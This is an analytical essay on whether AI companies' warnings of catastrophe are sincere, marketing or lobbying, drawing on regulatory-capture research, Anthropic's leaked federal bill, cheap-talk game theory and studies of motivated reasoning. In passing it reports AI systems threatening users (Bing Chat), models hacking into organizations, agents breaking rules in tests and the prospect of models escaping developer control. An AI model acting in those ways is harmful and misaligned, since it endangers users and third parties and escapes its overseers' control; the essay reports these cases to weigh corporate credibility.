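In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map how AI companies influence regulation more generally. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. The team used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, retaliating against whistleblowers and hyping technology. It then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from the experts' collection and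 sampled the other 75 from Reuters' coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles. The total is less reliable than it looks. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, so the results depend heavily on who picked the articles. The list also counts disregarding privacy or copyright law as capture, although a company can break a law without having any influence over it. The study is good evidence that AI companies have many ways to influence regulation, but Birhane and colleagues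 say they cannot tell whether any of the mechanisms changed a regulation, so it is weak evidence of how often the companies succeed.

### Future catastrophes and present harms

A third charge is Timnit Gebru's suspicion that companies talk about extinction to avoid talking about present harms. This could be true even if the warnings don't help sell anything. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco companies called for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention away from the harm their products already do by talking about much greater harm in the future, a tactic that even the nuclear industry never tried.

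Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events in Europe. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with documented problems in mind, such as discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

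This order of events does not show that the warnings weakened the law. The final AI Act kept its rules against discrimination and added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the "systemic risk" those models might pose. Talk of future dangers may have distracted some politicians, but it also led to these added duties.

The news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied offer only a rough check on the wider charge. Their Reuters sample starts in October 2023, after the moratorium call and von der Leyen's speech, and only 26 of its 75 articles come from the five months around the final negotiations over the AI Act. The researchers sorted the arguments that accompanied the mechanisms of capture into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape,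 in 15 per cent. Others concerned national interest and competitiveness. None of the 11 was a warning of catastrophe. The researchers were looking for arguments that justify weak regulation, so they may have missed warnings that seem to invite strong regulation. Still, if executives resisted regulation mainly by talking about extinction, the list would probably include some sign of it.

### Manufacturing doubt

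Companies can also resist regulation by insisting that nobody has proved any harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook". An industry promotes biased research that casts doubt on a risk, then tells the public there is not enough evidence to act. Companies used this playbook in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

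Casper and colleagues think some calls for "evidence-based AI policy" serve the same purpose. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not create new rules until they understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The same year, an article by 17 authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong AI policies. The article did not disclose that five of the authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others were co-founders of technology companies that regulation might affect. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

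These demands for evidence are especially hard to meet when the companies hold the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI web assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that make companies disclose information. Governments can adopt such rules without first proving that a catastrophe is likely, and if they don't, the proof may never become public.

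The undisclosed ties are a failing, but they do not show that anyone ran a campaign to spread doubt. People who honestly think the evidence is thin will say much the same things as people paid to say so, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group. Historians know what tobacco executives believed from the companies' internal documents. For AI, Casper and colleagues rely on affiliations and similar wording, which are much weaker evidence of motive.

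Doubt about present harm and warnings about future harm can come from the same corporate group. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for being addictive. Six months later, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind. Kayser-Bril would expect this combination, but YouTube's lawyers and DeepMind's scientists could have reached their positions independently.

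### Comparing the explanations with what companies do

A sincere executive and a cynical one can give the same speech, so words alone can't show which explanation is right. Their companies should behave differently, though, when safety costs money or when legislators offer to write a law.

| | If the warnings are sincere | If they are marketing | If they are lobbying against rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
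| When safety costs sales | The company gives up some sales | It gives up sales only when the publicity is worth more | It waits until rivals must do the same |
| What it tells investors and legislators | The same dangers | Power to investors, and little need for rules to legislators | Danger to legislators, and a secure lead to investors |
| Laws it supports | Binding rules, even if they are costly to itself | Weak rules or none | Rules that cost its rivals more |

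Anthropic's sales decisions are consistent with both sincere concern and clever advertising. The company first limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, and gave up revenue by doing so. But the restriction also drew a great deal of attention to a model that most people could not buy, and in June the company released a model of the same class to the public.

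Anthropic's dispute with the US military is harder to explain as marketing. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and government contractors. But the dispute was about how customers may use the models, not whether the models might escape control. That same month, Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back stronger models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It was reluctant to stop while competitors continued. A company sincerely worried about the risks might act the same way in a race, but so would a company waiting for rules to bind its rivals.

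Anthropic has warned investors of the same dangers it describes to the public, and its October prospectus includes the possibility of catastrophe. Companies have been less consistent with legislators. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In between, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition suggests that its warnings were not a plan to burden rivals with regulation, because the bill was a chance to do that.

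Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals have. In June 2025 Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic also backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which require developers to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such procedures, so these laws add little to its burden, and its support is weak evidence that it is willing to sacrifice its own interests.

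The industry is similarly divided in its political spending. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman gave his own money, so his support did not necessarily reflect OpenAI's position. The super PAC began with more than $100 million and is the industry's largest known political fund. It campaigns for light regulation and opposes the kind of rules that the warnings would justify. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

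### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is unusually good evidence because the company did not write it for the public. It can be compared with Amodei's policy essay from earlier in the year. The essay said the government should be able to block dangerous models, and that either a government agency or private evaluators authorized and inspected by the government should do the testing.

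Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

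*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Both require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licenses for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. The draft would also require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but it does not mention the harm of leaving the model available, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

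Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including the three that Anthropic had supported. This provision was already controversial in the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier version of that act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed that version. Anthropic's draft went further by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

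The draft is bad evidence for the theory that Anthropic wants expensive rules to hold back its rivals, since cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would hold back almost nobody. It fits better with the simpler commercial motive of wanting few restrictions on its own products, which is also what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. The gap between the essay and the draft is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic puts safety first whenever safety and commercial interest conflict.

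Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a less cynical explanation. He said the draft translated the company's public proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company's opening offer still shows what it would accept, and that Cimino did not address the central problems.

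Anthropic might fear the government as well as its own models. The Trump administration had already punished the company once, and an official who could block a model without going to court could use that power against a company the president disliked. Amodei had asked in his essay for protection against such political favoritism. That fear would explain why the draft requires the government to prove its case to a judge, but not why evaluators should be able to certify themselves, because a licensing body can be independent of the president.

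## What a listener can learn from a speaker with an interest

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's draft bill fell short of Amodei's essay because of self-interest or fear of the government. But a listener can learn something from a speaker with mixed motives, as long as the listener knows roughly what the speaker wants. Economists have studied how much the listener can learn, using models in which one person knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things.

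### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if listeners cannot verify it and the speaker faces no penalty for making it, even if it is false. A developer's claim that its agents pose little risk is cheap talk if it meets both conditions. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can still be informative, but give listeners only a rough idea of what the speaker knows.

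Suppose a developer knows how risky its new agent is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants its estimate to match the truth. The developer wants the estimate to be lower than the truth by a fixed amount *b*, which the regulator knows. If the risk is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, the developer would most like the regulator to believe 0.4. It does not want the regulator to believe 0, perhaps because it would also suffer if nobody took precautions. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the regulator's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

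The developer cannot credibly report the exact number. If the regulator believed every report, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, and the developer would then report 0.3.

Vaguer messages can work. Suppose the developer says "low" when the risk is below some cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, finds such cutoffs by looking for the speaker who is indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky's speaker wants to be overestimated, so the steps below are the mirror image:

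1. A regulator who hears "low" knows that the risk is between 0 and *c*, and its best estimate is the midpoint, *c*/2.
2. A regulator who hears "high" knows that the risk is between *c* and 1, and its best estimate is (1 + *c*)/2.
3. A developer whose risk is exactly *c* wants the regulator to believe *c* − *b*. It is indifferent if this lies halfway between the two estimates, so *c* − *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*.

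With *b* = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.7. "Low" covers risks from 0 to 0.7 and leads the regulator to estimate 0.35, while "high" covers 0.7 to 1 and leads to an estimate of 0.85. A developer whose risk is 0.7 would like the regulator to believe 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with a lower risk do better by saying "low" and those with a higher risk do better by saying "high", so neither group has a reason to lie.

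When *b* = 0.1, a third message would not work. For developers at the cutoffs to be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, each range has to be 4*b*, or 0.4, wider than the next riskier one. Three ranges would therefore take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the whole scale. If *b* falls to 0.05, three messages fit. If *b* is 0.25 or more, even two don't fit, because "low" would have to cover the entire scale. The regulator then learns nothing and has to guess 0.5 whatever the developer says.

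The regulator's estimates are correct on average despite the developer's bias. With *b* = 0.1, the regulator hears "low" 70 per cent of the time and "high" 30 per cent of the time, and its average estimate is 0.5, which matches the true average. But the bias makes the developer's reports less detailed. A developer that knows its risk is 0.69 says "low", and the regulator estimates about half that. The two messages still reduce the regulator's average squared error by 63 per cent compared with guessing. The developer also gains from this, and would gain more if it could commit itself to reporting the exact number.

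Another outcome, which economists call babbling, is always possible. If the regulator ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the regulator is then right to ignore them. A public that treats all statements from AI companies as noise could therefore make them uninformative.

The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A developer that wanted to look more dangerous by 0.1 would say "high" for any risk above 0.3, and the regulator would then estimate the risk at 0.65, instead of the 0.85 it would estimate if the developer wanted to look safer by the same amount. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows which way the speaker is biased. That is a fair assumption about Jensen Huang, whose company sells more chips when people worry less. It is much less fair for Anthropic, since critics who call its warnings marketing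 think it gains from looking dangerous.

A speaker with an interest can be more credible when comparing two things than when rating either one. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who profits equally from selling either. The seller would praise both goods regardless of quality, but has no reason to lie about which is better. The buyer can therefore believe the comparison, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that always wants to look safe might likewise be honest about whether its agents are more likely to help hackers or to escape human control. That reason for honesty disappears if the developer would rather discuss one danger than the other. It might prefer to discuss hacking, for example, because a warning about hacking also advertises its agents' skill.

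A listener can also compare the reports of several speakers who know the same fact. If the listener threatens to do what they would all hate most whenever their reports differ, each speaker does best by telling the truth as long as the others do. A regulator could in theory threaten to halt every developer's work if their accounts of the risk disagreed. But each developer mainly knows about its own models, and rivals could agree on a story beforehand.

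### Regulators and investors in the same audience

Developers seldom speak only to regulators. Legislators and investors both read Amodei's September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say. In its model, the truth is one of two possibilities, and each audience chooses between two actions that affect the speaker.

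Suppose a new agent is either powerful and dangerous or ordinary. Investors will pay more if they think it is powerful, and regulators will restrict it if they think it is dangerous. In private meetings, the developer would tell investors that the agent is powerful and regulators that it is ordinary, whichever is true, so neither group should believe what it hears. In public, the developer has to tell both groups the same thing. The table gives invented figures for what the developer gains by convincing each audience of the truth instead of the opposite.

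| Audience | If the agent is dangerous | If the agent is ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | +5 | −2 |
| Regulators | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

The developer loses only 2 by admitting to investors that an agent is ordinary, because they would soon have found out anyway. It loses only 3 by admitting to regulators that an agent is dangerous, because the restrictions also prevent some accidents that it would have had to pay for. When both audiences are listening, the developer does better by being honest, whether the agent is ordinary or dangerous. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Such a firm may be believed only when it talks to both at once.

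What a listener can learn from a developer's warnings depends on whether the developer's stakes change with the truth. Suppose the developer would gain 5 by convincing investors that an agent is powerful and lose 3 by convincing regulators that it is dangerous, whether or not the claims were true. If a warning convinced both groups, the developer would gain 2 overall, so it would call every agent dangerous. Listeners would then learn nothing from its warnings, even though each one hurt the developer with regulators.

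A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the candidate will read them. Similarly, a developer might tell a regulator about a security flaw that both want to fix, but deny it in public because investors would sell their shares. This is an argument for letting companies report some incidents confidentially. However, a speaker who has reason to be honest with each audience separately also has reason to be honest with both together.

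Even when public honesty would be credible, the speaker may prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. The loser will leave once the boss names the winner, but both may stay while they still hope to be chosen. The developer in the table is in a similar position if investors will buy and regulators will hold back unless they learn more. Staying vague is then worth 5 to the developer if the agent is dangerous and 4 if it is ordinary, compared with 2 for telling the truth.

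Some laboratory evidence suggests that speakers respond to these incentives. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had participants play a game with one sender and several receivers. Senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts messages to carry no information, and adding a receiver changed what they communicated.

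Farrell and Gibbons left open what listeners should infer when someone chooses to say in private what they could have said in public. Anthropic made that choice when it circulated its draft bill in confidence. It may have wanted comments on an unfinished text, but confidentiality also spared it a public comparison between the bill and Amodei's essay until Politico published the draft.

### When silence is bad news

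Some facts about AI agents can be checked. For example, a developer can publish the results of a safety test in enough detail for others to repeat it. The developer's main choice is then whether to publish. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, and concluded that listeners should read silence as bad news. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with Crawford and Sobel's.

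Suppose five developers run the same test, and their agents break the rules in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of trials. If all five stay silent, the public assumes the average, 30 per cent. The developers with 10 and 20 per cent look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent ones rises to 40 per cent, so the developer with 30 per cent publishes too. The one with 40 per cent follows, because the public would otherwise assume 45. Only the developer with 50 per cent stays silent, and the public can work out its result from that silence.

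Companies keep many unflattering facts to themselves without the public assuming the worst. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users. One reason the argument fails is that the public doesn't know what a company has tested. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the worst, and that half of all developers have not run the test and cannot prove that they haven't. Developers that have run it will then publish any result below about 0.59, and the public will assume a result of about 0.59 for every silent developer. A developer with a result of 0.95 therefore looks better if it stays silent, because the public can't distinguish it from developers that never ran the test. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

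A developer may also have innocent reasons not to publish. A full account of how an agent broke into a server might help criminals do the same, and test results may reveal trade secrets to rivals. A silent developer may therefore have a good result that was not worth the trouble of publishing. The reason must still be plausible for the information withheld. These concerns explain why a company leaves out the details of an attack, but not why it leaves out the fact that one happened.

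Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires everyone to agree on what counts as bad news. Agreement is easy for a test of whether an agent obeys its instructions, but harder for a test of hacking ability, where a high score may alarm a regulator and impress an investor. A developer that hides its score on such a test might be concealing a dangerous agent or a disappointing one.

Finally, listeners have to notice that something is missing. Specialists may see that a company has left out a test it reported for its previous model, but most people have never heard of the test. Laws that require developers to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents help, because the public then knows what to expect and can ask about gaps.

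### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act or statement that is informative because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by sending it. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 that speakers in Crawford and Sobel's model can sometimes convey more than words alone would allow if they can also "burn money", or visibly waste it. Kartik (2005) develops that result in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) notes that people usually communicate in several ways at once, and that in some of them speakers lose something by misrepresenting the facts. For instance, an AI executive can publish an essay for nothing but has to give up sales to delay a product.

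A costly action is a convincing signal of danger when the developer would gain from it only if the danger were real. A large cost alone is not enough. Suppose that delaying an agent's release costs a developer $100 million in sales and brings publicity worth $40 million. If the agent is dangerous, the delay also saves the developer $150 million in accident costs. The developer then gains $90 million by delaying a dangerous agent but loses $60 million by delaying a harmless one, so a delay is good evidence that the agent is dangerous.

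If the publicity is worth $120 million instead, a delay that costs $100 million in sales gains the developer $20 million even if the agent is harmless. Listeners then can't infer from the delay that the agent is dangerous. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how much the publicity was worth.

An employee who resigns over safety and gives up pay or shares may be sending a costly signal, but a listener can still ask what the employee gains by leaving.

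### Statements against interest

A statement against interest harms the speaker's position. People often believe such statements for that reason, and American courts have a rule about them. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. They exclude it because the speaker might have lied or misremembered, and the other side cannot cross-examine someone who is not there.

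The Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. Congress, make an exception to the rule against hearsay when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The statement might harm the speaker's finances or property, or expose them to a lawsuit or criminal charge. In a criminal case, other circumstances must clearly support a confession of this kind. New Jersey's rule, according to the New Jersey Courts, also covers statements against a person's "social interest" and applies even when the speaker could testify.

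The federal exception concerns what the speaker believed. Someone can sincerely confess to a mistake they did not make, just as an engineer can sincerely warn of a danger that does not exist. A warning that hurts the speaker's own interests is therefore better evidence of the speaker's honesty than of the danger itself.

Courts also separate the parts of a statement that are damaging to the speaker from the rest. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the confession of Reginald Harris, whose rental car had contained 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted transporting the drugs but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. When Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, the judge let a federal agent repeat the whole confession to the jury.

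The Supreme Court ruled that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the person making it. Harris gave up his only possible defense by admitting that he knew about the cocaine. He may have named Williamson in the hope of a shorter sentence, since courts often punish minor participants less severely than leaders. The Court observed that an effective way to lie is to mix falsehood with truth, especially truth that makes the speaker look bad. Harris had done this, and later admitted inventing parts of his first account.

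Four of the nine justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so his admissions added little to the evidence against him, and he used them to shift the blame. The same doubt applies when a company admits to an incident that its victims are about to report.

The Court's approach can help readers judge warnings from AI companies. Anthropic's report that three of its models had hacked into three organizations was against its interest, at least if nobody else was about to reveal it. Amodei's account of the attack on Hugging Face was not against Anthropic's interest, because the agents belonged to a rival. Neither was his argument that a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage. Readers can therefore place extra trust in the admission without extending it to the proposal for a slowdown.

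A company's warnings can also hurt it later, because the same federal rules let an opponent in a lawsuit use the company's statements against it, even if they weren't damaging when the company made them. Someone injured by an agent could cite a developer's public warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary listeners reason in a similar way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that in an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal became very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. In this and other studies, speakers who took positions that did not fit their background or situation seemed more honest and persuaded more people than speakers who said what listeners expected.

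Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tried to find out why. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their design. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The description was balanced enough to leave participants neutral. They then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor. In every version, the lawyer argued for protecting the river.

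The researchers told some participants that the candidate had been connected with environmental groups, and others that he had been connected with industry. They told some that his audience was company workers, and others that it was environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

The candidate was less persuasive when his background or audience could explain what he said. Participants thought a candidate with an environmental background was sincere but had a biased view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted that he meant it, which the researchers called reporting bias. He was more convincing when he came from industry or spoke to company workers, because the state of the river then seemed the most likely explanation for his views.

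These effects are not always reliable. Wood notes that some similar experiments failed to find them, and that in one, speakers who said what listeners expected were just as persuasive as speakers the listeners knew nothing about. Wood also predicted that self-damaging arguments would lose their advantage if they were too far from what listeners already believed, because listeners would still dismiss the speaker as biased. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd might react this way to any executive's warning.

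Speakers trying to persuade can exploit this kind of trust by revealing damaging information about themselves, a tactic researchers call "stealing thunder." Kotowski describes past findings on its effects as inconsistent, so a company could not count on it to work. All these experiments measure whom people believe, not whom they should believe.

### How far a warning should change someone's mind

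The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A statement with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and a higher ratio means stronger support for the claim.

Suppose a listener initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of agent is seriously dangerous. Its developer would issue a warning 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In 100 such cases, 20 would involve real danger, and the developer would warn about 12 of them. It would also warn about 16 of the 80 safe cases. After hearing a warning, the listener should therefore put the chance of serious danger at 12 out of 28, or 43 per cent.

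The table compares this case with two others. In one, the developer warns almost as readily when there is no danger as when there is, perhaps because warnings are good publicity. In the other, the warning is expensive to give. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with any figures.

| Type of warning | Probability if danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the warning |
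| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly selective | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% |
| Nearly automatic | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Costly | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |

The costly warning is the strongest evidence, mainly because the developer would so rarely give it if there were no danger. This holds even though the developer is only half as likely to give it when the danger is real. The absence of a costly warning is much less informative. It should lower the listener's estimate that the danger is real only from 20 to about 15 per cent, because most developers facing a real danger would not give the warning.

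The same calculation works for reassurance. Suppose a chip supplier would dismiss the danger with probability 0.99 if it were unreal and 0.9 if it were real. A listener who hears the dismissal should lower their estimate that the danger is real from 20 per cent to about 18.5 per cent. If the supplier issued a warning instead, the listener should raise the estimate to 71 per cent, the same as after a developer's costly warning. Jensen Huang's assurances may be sincere and even correct, but listeners can't learn much from them if he would have given them whether or not the danger was real.

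Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached them separately. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the estimate from 20 to 87 per cent. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, but they were reacting to the same text and had some of the same interests. Musk had also been warning about AI for years, so he would probably have agreed whatever the newest agents had done that summer.

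A listener can judge how much a warning reveals without deciding whether the speaker is a cynic. A sincere person who is quick to see catastrophe may, like the publicity seeker, warn with probability 0.6 when there is danger and 0.5 when there is not. Their warnings would then be equally strong evidence of danger.

A warning from a company that builds AI agents is therefore strong evidence only if an unfounded warning would not have benefited the company. Amodei's general call for a coordinated slowdown does not clearly pass this test, because the slowdown he proposed would have protected Anthropic's lead and required it to give up little unless others joined. His commitment to admit outside evaluators regardless of what rivals did comes closer, since evaluators with real access could find something the company would rather hide.

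## How a stake changes what people believe

People who would profit from a conclusion often come to believe it, and then repeat it as sincerely in private as in public. A financial stake can therefore also keep a company's staff from noticing a danger, in which case the company is not hiding anything about it that outside evaluators could find.

### Lying, selective emphasis and motivated reasoning

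Suppose three executives each leave the public thinking that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, when the evidence supports 10 per cent. The first believes the chance is 10 per cent but says it is 1 per cent. The second also believes it is 10 per cent and says nothing false, but describes only the tests the agent passed. The third believes it is 1 per cent. She hoped the agent was safe, so she searched for flaws in every test it failed and accepted every test it passed. This is motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants while sincerely believing that one is weighing the evidence.

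Tests of honesty compare what people say with what they think. A leaked memo would expose an executive who lied about an agent's risks, and a full list of test results would expose one who mentioned only the good results. But if an executive sincerely and wrongly believed the agent was safe, her memos would match her speeches, and she would bet her savings on the agent. Her mistake would be discovered only if someone with no preference about the answer re-examined the failed tests, or if an accident revealed it.

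Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that a doctor with a conflict of interest often doesn't know which treatment is best and sincerely settles on the more profitable one. They say people misunderstand these conflicts because they imagine a doctor who knows the best treatment and lies to prescribe a more profitable one. The risks of AI agents are at least as uncertain, so developers and critics have plenty of room to sincerely settle on the views that benefit them financially.

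### How quickly people come to believe their own side

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favor their clients. This might be because lawyers choose whom to represent, as Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. Experimenters rule out this explanation by assigning sides at random. If the two sides then consistently disagree about the same evidence, the assignment must be the cause.

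In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published an experiment about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Participants worked in pairs, one on each side, and read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case. Each privately judged what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing within $5,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that some participants learned their side before reading the testimony, and others only after making both judgements. Pairs who knew their sides while reading settled less often, apparently because their beliefs were further apart. When other researchers repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, the effect on settlements was much smaller, and their analysis favored there being no effect.

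Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students, whose course grades depended on how well they did. In ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's prediction of the judge's award was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. The actual award was $30,560. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, but 35 per cent of these pairs still failed to settle within half an hour.

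The researchers asked the remaining pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. The gap between their predictions fell to $4,676, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. There were just 23 of these pairs, so the true gap could be more than $10,000. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some students may simply have adjusted their predictions to match.

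In the team's earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. An AI company may therefore achieve less by warning its staff against wishful thinking than by making them write down the strongest argument that an agent is dangerous.

Spamann's own experiment involved 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Some argued for the government, some for the accused trader, and the rest acted as judges. In most classes, students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less when they predicted how the real court would rule. More than half of those who argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued against it. A reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

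These students had finished arguing when they made their predictions, and they gained nothing by predicting a win for their side. Spamann therefore avoids the term motivated reasoning and suggests that people may distort the evidence to fit a coherent story, which they still believe after the motive has gone. If so, a critic who has argued for years that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, could have the same bias without a financial stake.

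Experience only partly protects people from coming to believe the side they argue for. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where they were assigned a side at random and had 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters became more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Hearing an hour of debate did not remove the bias, and raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but just as biased in their confidence. The shifts were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and overall the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies.

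### Overconfidence that helps to persuade

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more effectively, since someone who believes a false claim has no doubts to hide. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well.

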